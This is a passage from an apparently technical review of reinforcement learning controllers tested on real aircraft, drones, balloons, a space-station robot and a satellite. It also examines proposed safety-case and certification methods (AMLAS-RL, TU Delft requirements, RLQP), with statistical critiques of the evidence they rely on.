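In September 2024, X-62A flights tested a barrier-function filter, the kind of safeguard considered in the earlier hazard analysis by Hobbs and colleagues. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports success at all 14 test points, including some where the pilot deliberately pushed against the safety limits. A human pilot supplied the commands, so the flights did not test the filter with a learned policy.

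In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced a further trial, Have Remy, in which its software flew the X-62A through manoeuvres to evade a missile. The Aviationist quotes the company's claims of over 100 test points and "robust sim-to-real transfer". A test point is a single planned condition or manoeuvre, and one flight can include many. The company mentions billions of simulated missions, which would fit reinforcement learning, but it does not name the training method or say how many test points failed. Test pilots on board could again disengage the software.

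### Loon's balloons

Loon, which provided internet access from high-altitude balloons, put a reinforcement learning policy into regular service. Loon's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this as, to the company's knowledge, the first deployment of reinforcement learning in a production aerospace system.

A Loon balloon had no propeller for steering, so it pumped air in or out to change height and look for a wind blowing in a useful direction. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric looney tunes using RL*, a blog post by tkukurin (2020), describes the task as staying within 50 kilometres of a ground station. The policy could ascend, descend or stay at the same height, and it earned a reward of 1 for each step within range. It had only sparse wind measurements and imperfect forecasts, and each change of height used battery power.

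The policy learned in simulation and then controlled balloons at several places around the world. In a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific Ocean, it did better than Loon's previous algorithm.

Mistakes in Loon's task had unusually mild consequences. A poor choice could let the balloon drift out of range, which interrupted service but did not by itself endanger anyone, and the policy could look for a better wind later. The reward was also much closer to what the operator wanted than the driving rewards that favoured a crash over staying parked.

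Even so, one balloon flying for 39 days logs only 936 hours. If it had no dangerous failure in that time, the zero-failure formula would give an upper limit of about three such failures per 1,000 hours. The company closed in 2021, according to Kowatek's *How stratospheric balloons navigate the skies*, so its use of the policy ended after a short period in service.

### Swift and its ten defeats

Drone racing leaves much less room for error. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a quadcopter that raced three human champions around a 75-metre indoor circuit with seven square gates. Each race lasted three laps.

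Swift used only its own camera and motion sensors. One part of the system estimated the drone's position by combining conventional algorithms with a neural network that recognised gates. A small policy, trained by reinforcement learning, turned this estimate into thrust and rotation commands. The training reward favoured moving towards the next gate and keeping it in view.

A policy trained only in the original simulator would have flown poorly on the real drone, so the researchers flew the drone around the track and recorded how its motion and position estimates differed from the simulation. They added models of these differences to the simulator and continued training the policy in it.

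Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. It beat Alex Vanover in five of nine races, Thomas Bitmatta in four of seven and Marvin Schaepper in six of nine. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two happened because Swift was slower.

Swift crashed in at least eight of 25 races, or 32%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 54%. The true count could be higher, because under the rules a drone could continue after a crash and still win.

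Swift's policy could not observe its opponent, which helps to explain the four collisions between drones. It also could not detect whether it was winning. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash, while Swift always tried to finish as quickly as possible. Swift had not learned to recover from a crash, and its vision system could fail if the lighting changed how the track looked.

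*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) reports that a separate policy beat the same three pilots in time trials in June 2022. A motion-capture system, which tracks the drone with external cameras, gave the policy a near-perfect position estimate. The policy flew closer to the gate edges than the pilots did, which saves time but leaves less room for error.

### Racing without external cameras

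In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi against other autonomous drones and human champions. The organisers allowed a single onboard camera and no external tracking. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that had three layers of 64 neurons and set the four motor speeds 500 times a second. Other software on the drone estimated its position from the camera and motion sensors.

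The Delft drone's win does not show that it was reliable, since the organisers' results list no finishing time for either it or its human opponent in the final. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, the Delft drone flew into another team's drone because it too had no way of detecting competitors.

The team trained several policies with different balances of speed and caution. The most dependable, M23, succeeded in 38 of 43 flights, and Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of its failures to development or hardware problems. M17, which won the main time trial, succeeded in five of seven. Both crashes followed the accelerometer reaching its 16 g limit, which corrupted the position estimate. The researchers replaced the faulty readings with predictions from a model of the drone, and the next three flights succeeded. Three successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as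 high as 63%.

A badly placed camera cable caused other failures by picking up interference from nearby electronics. The interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten flights, two of which ended in crashes. On one of these two flights, the drone flew more than 25 metres without a valid image and passed through a gate before hitting the next one.

The simulator predicted completion times well but crash rates poorly. Every policy succeeded in about 90% of its 100 simulated flights, even with large random changes to the drone's properties. Errors in the camera-based position estimate caused some of the real crashes, and the simulator did not model these errors accurately.

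The crashes also don't measure the policy alone because, according to *SkyDreamer* (2025), the drones that have beaten champions are still modular systems that rely partly on classical algorithms.

### Racing against several drones

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, addressed collisions between drones. Their policy receives the relative position and velocity of every competitor, and they trained it in simulation against many different opponents. They then raced physical drones on the Swift track, using motion capture to supply the drones' positions.

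The choice of training opponents affected how reliably the drones raced. In simulation, policies trained without opponents had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate when four identical copies raced each other. Policies trained together in a fixed group avoided one another almost perfectly, but they completed only about 60% of the race on average against copies of themselves, apparently because they had learned the habits of their training partners. The policy trained against varied opponents completed about 90% of the race with four drones, the number used in training, and 56% with eight.

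On physical drones, the new policy completed 100% of the race in solo trials, in races between two or three autonomous drones, and in five duels with Schaepper. In races between four autonomous drones, it completed an average of 90.87% of the race.

Geles and colleagues measured how much of the race each drone flew before any crash, so that last figure doesn't show how many drones crashed. Three races with four drones each make 12 flights of 21 gates, or 252 gates in total. An average of 90.87% means that the drones passed 229 gates and missed 23. One drone can miss at most 21 in a race, so at least two of the 12 flights must have ended in a crash, and at most 83% were completed.

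The measure can also miss collisions. In one duel, the autonomous drone and Schaepper's drone touched in mid-air, but the autonomous drone's completion rate was still 100%.

Schaepper completed 53% of the race on average in the duels and 58% against three autonomous drones. Geles and colleagues suggest that he took more risks because he was usually behind. Nine races in total are weak evidence of how he and the policy would compare in ordinary flight. He also flew from a camera view, while the policy received precise positions.

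### A failed docking on the space station

In 2025, researchers tested reinforcement learning policies in orbit on two very different machines. The earlier test used Astrobee, a cube-shaped NASA robot about 30 centimetres wide that uses electric fans to fly around inside the International Space Station. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*. They believe it was the first use of reinforcement learning to control a free-flying robot in space.

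The US Naval Research Laboratory team trained the policy with PPO in simulation, varying the target position and, in some runs, the robot's mass. The policy's inputs were the robot's velocities and its errors in position and orientation, and its outputs were force and torque. Astrobee's existing software estimated the robot's position and operated the fans.

The test took place on 27 May 2025. In about seven minutes, the robot attempted eight manoeuvres: undocking, two rotations, a short translation, and two docking attempts, each preceded by a move into position. The first docking attempt failed. When the position error exceeded a preset limit, Astrobee automatically switched to its standard controller, which held the robot still. An operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded.

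This is the switching form of runtime assurance, and it worked when the team needed it. Recovery was easy because the standard controller only had to hold the robot in place.

Chapin and colleagues suspect that the station's movement made the robot misjudge its position in the failed docking, but they could not determine the cause from the available data. One failure in eight manoeuvres is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from below 1% to 53%.

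The policy was also less accurate than the standard controller. In a simulated undocking, it slightly overshot the target and ended with a significant error in orientation. The researchers think it could adapt better to conditions such as an unknown load or a failed thruster, but they did not test either on this flight.

### A satellite with unreliable wheels

InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram satellite built by the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin. It turns by changing the speed of three internal reaction wheels, since spinning a wheel one way rotates the satellite the other way. On 30 October 2025, a learned policy controlled these wheels for the first time. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, call it the first successful in-orbit demonstration of an AI-based attitude controller, which controls the direction a spacecraft points.

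The team trained the policy entirely in simulation with a variant of PPO. Once a second, the policy receives the pointing error, rotation rates, wheel speeds and magnetic field, and outputs a torque for each wheel. After the first test, the researchers trained it further to stay within tighter safety limits.

A separate program called the Safety Cage enforced those limits. It capped the wheel speeds and would switch the controller off if the satellite rotated faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis. Each experiment could last no more than 15 minutes. InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides, so it can generate enough power even while tumbling. Unlike an aeroplane close to the ground, it can switch off the controller and wait for an operator.

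The real wheels had faults that the researchers deliberately left out of the simulator to see whether the policy could handle them. A wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after being switched on. At low speeds the wheels sometimes did not respond, and the speed readings could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute.

In all 13 manoeuvres across two experiments, the policy brought the satellite within 1 degree of its target on all three axes and kept it there for at least 15 seconds. It took an average of 75 seconds, compared with 42 seconds in matching simulations. The Safety Cage never intervened. Thirteen successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 21% per manoeuvre.

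The satellite's standard controller met the 1-degree criterion in only five of 13 manoeuvres, though its movements were smoother. Its designers had tuned it for a mission whose most demanding task required an accuracy of only 17 degrees, so a controller designed for higher accuracy would have been a fairer comparison.

Djebko and colleagues also measured the pointing error by adding up gyroscope readings, without an accurate external reference such as a star camera. If the gyroscope drifted, the satellite could have pointed in the wrong direction while its data still showed an error below 1 degree.

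### Why incident reports rarely identify reinforcement learning

Failure rates for reinforcement learning policies are hard to estimate from public accident records, because reports on aircraft, drones, driverless cars and robots rarely say how the developers trained the software. If a delivery robot hits a cyclist, for example, the report may give the speed, the place and the injuries without saying whether the planner was a reinforcement learning policy, a network that imitates drivers or a conventional program. So even if the records attributed no accidents to reinforcement learning, some could still have happened.

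Even investigators who know the training method need detailed data to find the cause of a failure. The Delft team could explain M17's crashes because the drone had recorded its sensor readings. Reprocessing those recordings with the corrected position estimator showed the drone heading for the gate, while the original estimator had lost track of the drone. The Astrobee team also knew which policy was flying, but did not have enough data to explain the failed docking.

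Some failures cannot be traced to a single component. Suppose a racing policy steers a drone to clear a gate by 20 centimetres, but the drone's position estimate is off by 25 centimetres and it hits the gate. Either a wider margin or a better estimate would have prevented the crash. An investigator who records only "position error" leaves out the policy's narrow margin.

Investigators could separate these causes if operators stored the exact network, its inputs and its commands, and could replay the event with one component changed at a time. Calculating a failure rate would also require the total time such policies spend in use, which accident databases normally omit.

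### Exposure, failures and safeguards

| Trial | Exposure | Failures reported | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, ACE | 21 flights with changing software | No pilot interventions in dogfights; some overly aggressive approaches | Safety pilots, altitude and separation limits |
| X-62A, missile evasion | Over 100 test points | Not stated | Test pilots able to disengage |
| Loon | 39-day experiment, plus regular service | Performed better than the earlier algorithm | Drifting out of range not dangerous in itself |
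| Swift | 25 races | At least 8 crashes | Uncrewed drone on a dedicated track |
| MonoRace, policy M23 | 43 flights | 5 | Uncrewed drone; rejection of corrupted images |
| Geles and colleagues, four autonomous drones | 3 races, 12 individual results | At least 2 crashes | Uncrewed drones; policy trained to avoid others |
| Astrobee | 8 manoeuvres in about 7 minutes | 1 failed docking | Automatic switch to standard controller |
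| InnoCube | 13 manoeuvres in two experiments | None | Safety Cage, 15-minute limit |

The trials show that a policy trained in simulation can control a real machine, sometimes without further training on it. InnoCube's policy also handled wheel faults that its simulator did not include. The robots that succeeded in simulated homes but failed in real ones had raised doubts about whether policies could move from simulation to reality. The trials resolve those doubts, at least for policies that receive positions and velocities instead of raw images.

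These trials do not establish a failure rate low enough for certification. Even showing that a policy meets the limit for major failures, 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, would require about 300,000 flight hours without a major failure, and the Astrobee test lasted seven minutes. Longer trials would help only if developers kept the policy unchanged and recorded every activation of a safeguard, including harmless ones such as Astrobee's switch to its standard controller.

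## Assurance arguments written for reinforcement learning

A developer who has tests, proofs and flight records for a policy still has to explain how together they show that the policy is acceptably safe. Makers of driverless cars do this in a safety case. Several research groups have worked out what a safety case should contain for a component trained by reinforcement learning.

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, drew an early outline in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram language for safety arguments. Rectangles contain claims, parallelograms contain the reasoning that links them, and a diamond marks a claim that still needs support. Their top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, depends on four narrower ones:

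- The system is in a safe configuration.
- It can change its behaviour safely as it learns.
- If it cannot, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- It remains safe in that state.

Bragg and Habli gave no evidence for any of the four claims. They were writing about systems that keep learning in service, where an argument written before deployment may soon be out of date. If a policy is frozen, the second claim matters only when the developer retrains the policy.

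### AMLAS-RL on the delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues applied a much more detailed process, AMLAS-RL, to their delivery vehicle. It adapts AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method for building safety cases for supervised learning. Each of its six stages produces evidence and a written part of the argument.

In *stage 1*, engineers set safety requirements for the whole vehicle. According to a hazard study, about 20 time steps in unsafe zones can seriously endanger the cargo, and recovering a damaged vehicle puts workers at risk. The engineers therefore require the vehicle to reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and collide in no more than 10% of missions.

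In *stage 2*, they turn these into requirements on the learned component. If the component were an object detector, they would have to work out how many missed objects the vehicle can tolerate. Here the policy controls the whole vehicle, so the three requirements apply to it unchanged.

Stage 3 of AMLAS sets four criteria for a dataset: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Imrie and colleagues apply the same criteria to the simulator. Its sensor readings should resemble those of the real vehicle, its physics should be correct, training should visit situations in suitable proportions, and the simulated conditions should cover the operating domain. An assessor can then examine the simulator in place of the dataset that EASA's process calls for. In their example, however, Imrie and colleagues simply state that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, which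 a manufacturer of a real vehicle would have to prove.

An independent team also writes a verification plan in stage 3 and keeps it from the developers, who therefore cannot tune the policy to the final tests.

In *stage 4*, the developers write the reward, train the policy and test it. This stage does not carry the first requirement through to the policy, because the reward has no term for energy and the policy cannot observe how much energy remains. Apart from discounting, nothing in training encourages the vehicle to arrive before its energy runs out.

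In *stage 5*, the independent team carries out its plan. It runs the vehicle in random and deliberately difficult trials, and it builds a simplified model that describes each situation by the stage of the journey, the remaining energy, and the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones. The team uses 5,000 runs to estimate the probability of moving from one situation to another. A program called PRISM then calculates the probability of each outcome.

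| Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | 500 random trials | 250 trials near the obstacle | Calculated from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| At most 20 steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 on average | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average | 17.52 on average |
| Collide in at most 10% of missions | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

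Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle generally meets its requirements but fails the first two near the obstacle, and they advise returning to stage 3.

The evidence for the first requirement is weaker than this. With 1,000 trials, a measured success rate of 60.2% is consistent with a true rate between 57% and 63%. If the true rate were 60.4%, the team would typically need about 40,000 trials to show with 95% confidence that it exceeds 60%. The apparent failure near the obstacle could also be due to chance, since a success rate of 57.6% in 250 trials is consistent with a true rate above 60%.

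For the second requirement, even the model gives only an average, and some missions can exceed the limit even when the average does not. The average of 23.48 does prove that some missions near the obstacle exceeded it.

The random trials support the claim that the vehicle meets the collision requirement in simulation. Near the obstacle, however, 19 collisions in 250 trials are consistent with a true rate as high as 11%, so the team has not shown that the vehicle meets the requirement there.

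*Stage 6* tests the policy inside the complete system and keeps a log of erroneous behaviour. The log has to record sequences of actions, because a single command may look harmless. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that has learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which could endanger its cargo. They describe this stage but did not carry it out, because their vehicle failed stage 5. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.

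Imrie and colleagues report that another group has written a complete safety case for a learned component on a physical test car, the Quanser QCar. That group applied three of the AMLAS stages to an existing component, so the argument could not influence its training.

### Requirements proposed at TU Delft

Under AMLAS-RL, engineers decide how much evidence is enough. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) instead proposes requirements that become stricter as the possible harm and the system's autonomy increase. Its four levels run from D, for minor effects that a person can correct, to A, for catastrophic effects. An applicant must meet the requirements for its system's level and all lower levels.

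The requirements cover the choice of algorithm, the training environment, the simulated vehicle, and the policy's actions, hazards and later updates. At level D, the applicant mostly declares that the training conditions were representative, while at level C it has to show this. At level A, it must train the policy in a safe real environment or a highly accurate simulator, use real data from the vehicle, and test every range of operation and the worst cases.

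Ribeiro and colleagues also consider policies that pass through a bad situation to reach a better one. An air traffic policy might, for example, briefly bring two aircraft closer together to save fuel later. At levels A and B, the applicant has to show that the policy never does this.

For levels A and B, the proposal treats small policies stored as tables differently from deep networks. Engineers can examine every entry in a table but cannot do the same for a deep network, so Ribeiro and colleagues would limit the network to combinations of states and actions that the applicant has already tested. This limit is hard to apply to continuous sensor readings. The flare policy will almost never receive exactly the same height, speed and pitch twice, so a rule requiring exact matches would keep it switched off. If the rule allows readings close to the tested ones, someone has to decide how close,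 and small differences can grow in a closed loop.

The proposal contains no numerical failure rate. It requires rare-event simulation and an estimate of how likely each hazard is, but does not specify how many trials an applicant needs. Ribeiro and colleagues did not apply the requirements to a real system, leaving that for future work.

### Perturbation tests in the Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process

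Researchers at Michigan Technological University, the company ARiA and a US Army laboratory start from the policy's failures. Their slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), divide development into seven steps, from requirements through reward design and training to use. Developers repeat the process for several algorithms and compare the trained policies. They test each policy with missing observations, sensor and action noise, changes in its surroundings, and delayed inputs.

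In *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) applied this to drone landing and added statistical bounds on robustness. Without suitable training, policies failed up to 60% more often when several disturbances occurred together. For example, a 5% failure rate would rise to 8% if the 60% is a relative increase, or to 65% if it is in percentage points.

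The process relies on a hazard analysis that *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail. This analysis adapts the systems-theoretic process analysis that Hobbs and colleagues used for the X-62A. The original method examines the signals between a system's parts, but a policy that turns sensor readings directly into commands has no separate parts to examine. *RL-STPA* therefore divides the mission into phases. For a simulated delivery drone in a forest, these are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing.

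They then list ways in which the policy could act unsafely in each phase. When the drone approaches a tree, it might fail to turn, or turn too late or too little. It might also swerve when there is no tree. Testing the phases separately makes it easier to find where a policy fails, but could miss failures that begin in one phase and appear in the next. For example, the policy might avoid trees reliably from the test's fixed starting point but not from the speed and angle at which the drone finishes take-off.

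The drone passed a single tree in every run in calm air, in 95% of runs in wind of 4.5 metres per second and in 55% at 9 metres per second. With three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 90% of runs. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the policy was safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those in training.

That conclusion is too strong. The researchers ran the main scenarios 20 times each. If they did the same at 4.5 metres per second, one failure in 20 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 22%. The drone also broke their requirement to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, even in calm air with one tree. They did not count this as a failure because the drone did not crash.

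The paper's test plan lists eight kinds of disturbance, including fog, blocked sensors and slow motors, but the published drone results vary only the wind and the trees. Testing five levels of each disturbance in every combination would take 5⁸ = 390,625 settings, or about 7.8 million runs at 20 per setting.

After the developers added wind to the training, the policy's success rate in the difficult wind condition rose from 55% to 95%, according to slides by Senczyszyn and colleagues. The slides don't include results for the retrained policy in calm air or among three trees. Retraining could have made it worse in either condition.

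| Demand | AMLAS-RL | TU Delft requirements | RLQP and its hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements traceability | Links hazards to requirements and tests; in the example, energy is missing from the reward and observations | Applicant justifies the algorithm and shows which states lead to which actions | Links losses to hazards, safety limits and unsafe actions |
| Coverage of the operating domain | Four questions about the simulator, then random and targeted trials | Increases with level, up to all ranges of operation at level A; no measure of coverage | Planned grid of disturbances; drone example varies wind and trees |
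| Absence of unintended behaviour | Targeted trials and a log of errors; log not yet used | Checks on actions; at levels A and B, deep networks limited to tested combinations | Search for unsafe actions in each mission phase; no guarantee of finding all |
| Quantified failure rate | Collision limit of 10% per mission, supported for random starts in simulation | No numerical target | Success rates from about 20 runs per condition in the drone example |
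| Control of changes after retraining | Return to earlier stages and repeat the affected work | New certification after retraining at level B and after any change at level A | Repeat the hazard analysis and tests after each change |

None of the three comes close to showing a failure rate that aviation would accept for a serious hazard. Ribeiro and colleagues give the clearest rules for retraining. AMLAS-RL connects its requirements to its evidence most fully, and RLQP has the most detailed plan for looking for failures.

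### When an air traffic controller decides

If a person approves every action, the policy may not need such a low failure rate. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* considers a case from Project Bluebird, which the Alan Turing Institute runs with the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's air traffic control provider. The researchers used PPO to train a policy in simulated sectors of the high-altitude airspace that the London Area Control Centre handles. The policy recommends turns and altitude changes that keep aircraft apart and close to their planned routes.

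The case study describes a hypothetical trial with live traffic, but the policy is still in simulation. In the trial, a controller would see each recommendation and could accept, change or reject it, and only the controller would speak to pilots. The policy would stay frozen, and a safety officer would watch the trial. The case study first says the policy has passed an assessment based on the training course for human controllers, but later treats whether it should take that assessment at all as an open question.

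The controller acts as a monitor, so reliability is calculated much as it is in runtime assurance. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous and the controller misses one dangerous recommendation in 100. If the policy's errors and the controller's misses are independent, one recommendation in 100,000 is dangerous and gets through. The policy can therefore have a failure rate 100 times that of the complete system.

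But a controller's attention depends on how well the policy performs. According to the case study, people who mostly watch a reliable system gradually lose their awareness of the traffic. Suppose developers improve the policy until only one recommendation in 10,000 is dangerous, but the controller, who now rarely sees a mistake, misses one in ten of these. One recommendation in 100,000 would still be both dangerous and missed, so the better policy would not have made the system safer.

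The controller and the policy may also rely on the same bad information. If the radar data are out of date, the policy may recommend a dangerous turn that looks safe on the controller's screen. The policy can also fail to recommend anything when two aircraft are converging, which leaves the controller with no recommendation to check.

The developers could measure how often controllers miss dangerous recommendations by inserting some into simulator sessions. By the zero-failure formula, the controllers would have to catch about 300 in a row to show a miss rate below 1%. Controllers who expect planted errors may be unusually alert, so the errors would have to be rare and the sessions long.

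Explanations could help controllers find mistakes, but reading them takes time, and controllers often have only seconds to decide. The researchers are also considering using the critic's estimate of future reward as a warning signal. A sudden drop in the estimate may mean the situation is getting worse. But if the reward gives too little weight to a rare danger, the estimate could stay high as the danger approaches.

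A policy needs less assurance when a human decides whether to act on its suggestions, especially when mistakes are easy to recognise and there is time to correct them. Both conditions held for the Collins Aerospace cruise-level function, where a poor suggestion has little effect. They hold less well in air traffic control, where a developer would need evidence about how the policy and the controller work together.

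### Good form and weak evidence

Critics of safety cases often say that a tidy argument can make weak evidence look convincing. Supporters reply that the structure shows exactly where evidence is missing. The published examples give some support to both views.

AMLAS-RL requires an independent team to look for dangerous situations, and this requirement stopped a policy that had passed its developers' tests. The team started the vehicle near the obstacle and found that it spent too long in unsafe zones.

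Imrie and colleagues also mix up two codes. They use code 2 for a collision and code 3 for reaching the goal in their model, but reverse the codes in the properties they check. As printed, the properties require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions and reach its goal in at most 10%. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably a slip in the text. But a reader who only checked that the argument included model checking would not notice it.

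The drone example is more worrying because the mistake affects the conclusion. Senczyszyn and colleagues set a minimum distance, report that the drone broke it, and still call the policy safe in those conditions. In their earlier slides, they report that the drone kept the minimum distance in the baseline test. The drone succeeded in 55% of runs in a wind of 9 metres per second, which they call medium in the paper and heavy in the slides. An operator needs the speed to know when to keep the drone on the ground.

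The structure did not prevent these problems, but it made them easier to find because the researchers published their requirements alongside the results. The reliability of a safety case therefore depends on the assessor, who has to redo the calculations and compare each claim with the original data. The weakest entries are those that require no data, such as the declarations that Ribeiro and colleagues accept at level D, though errors at that level should do little harm.

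### Acceptance by regulators

None of these publications reports that a regulator has accepted an assurance argument for a reinforcement learning component. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2024 that aviation authorities had no specific guidelines for certifying one, and EASA's later guidance is still a draft. The air traffic control case study finds no established route to approval for such a system in live UK airspace. The US Army funded the RLQP work and Army researchers helped write it, but neither amounts to approval.

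An authority may have accepted such an argument without publishing it. Road-vehicle authorities do not require a particular training method when they judge safety cases, so an approved vehicle could contain a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Other developers cannot learn what evidence was sufficient unless the manufacturer or the authority publishes the argument.
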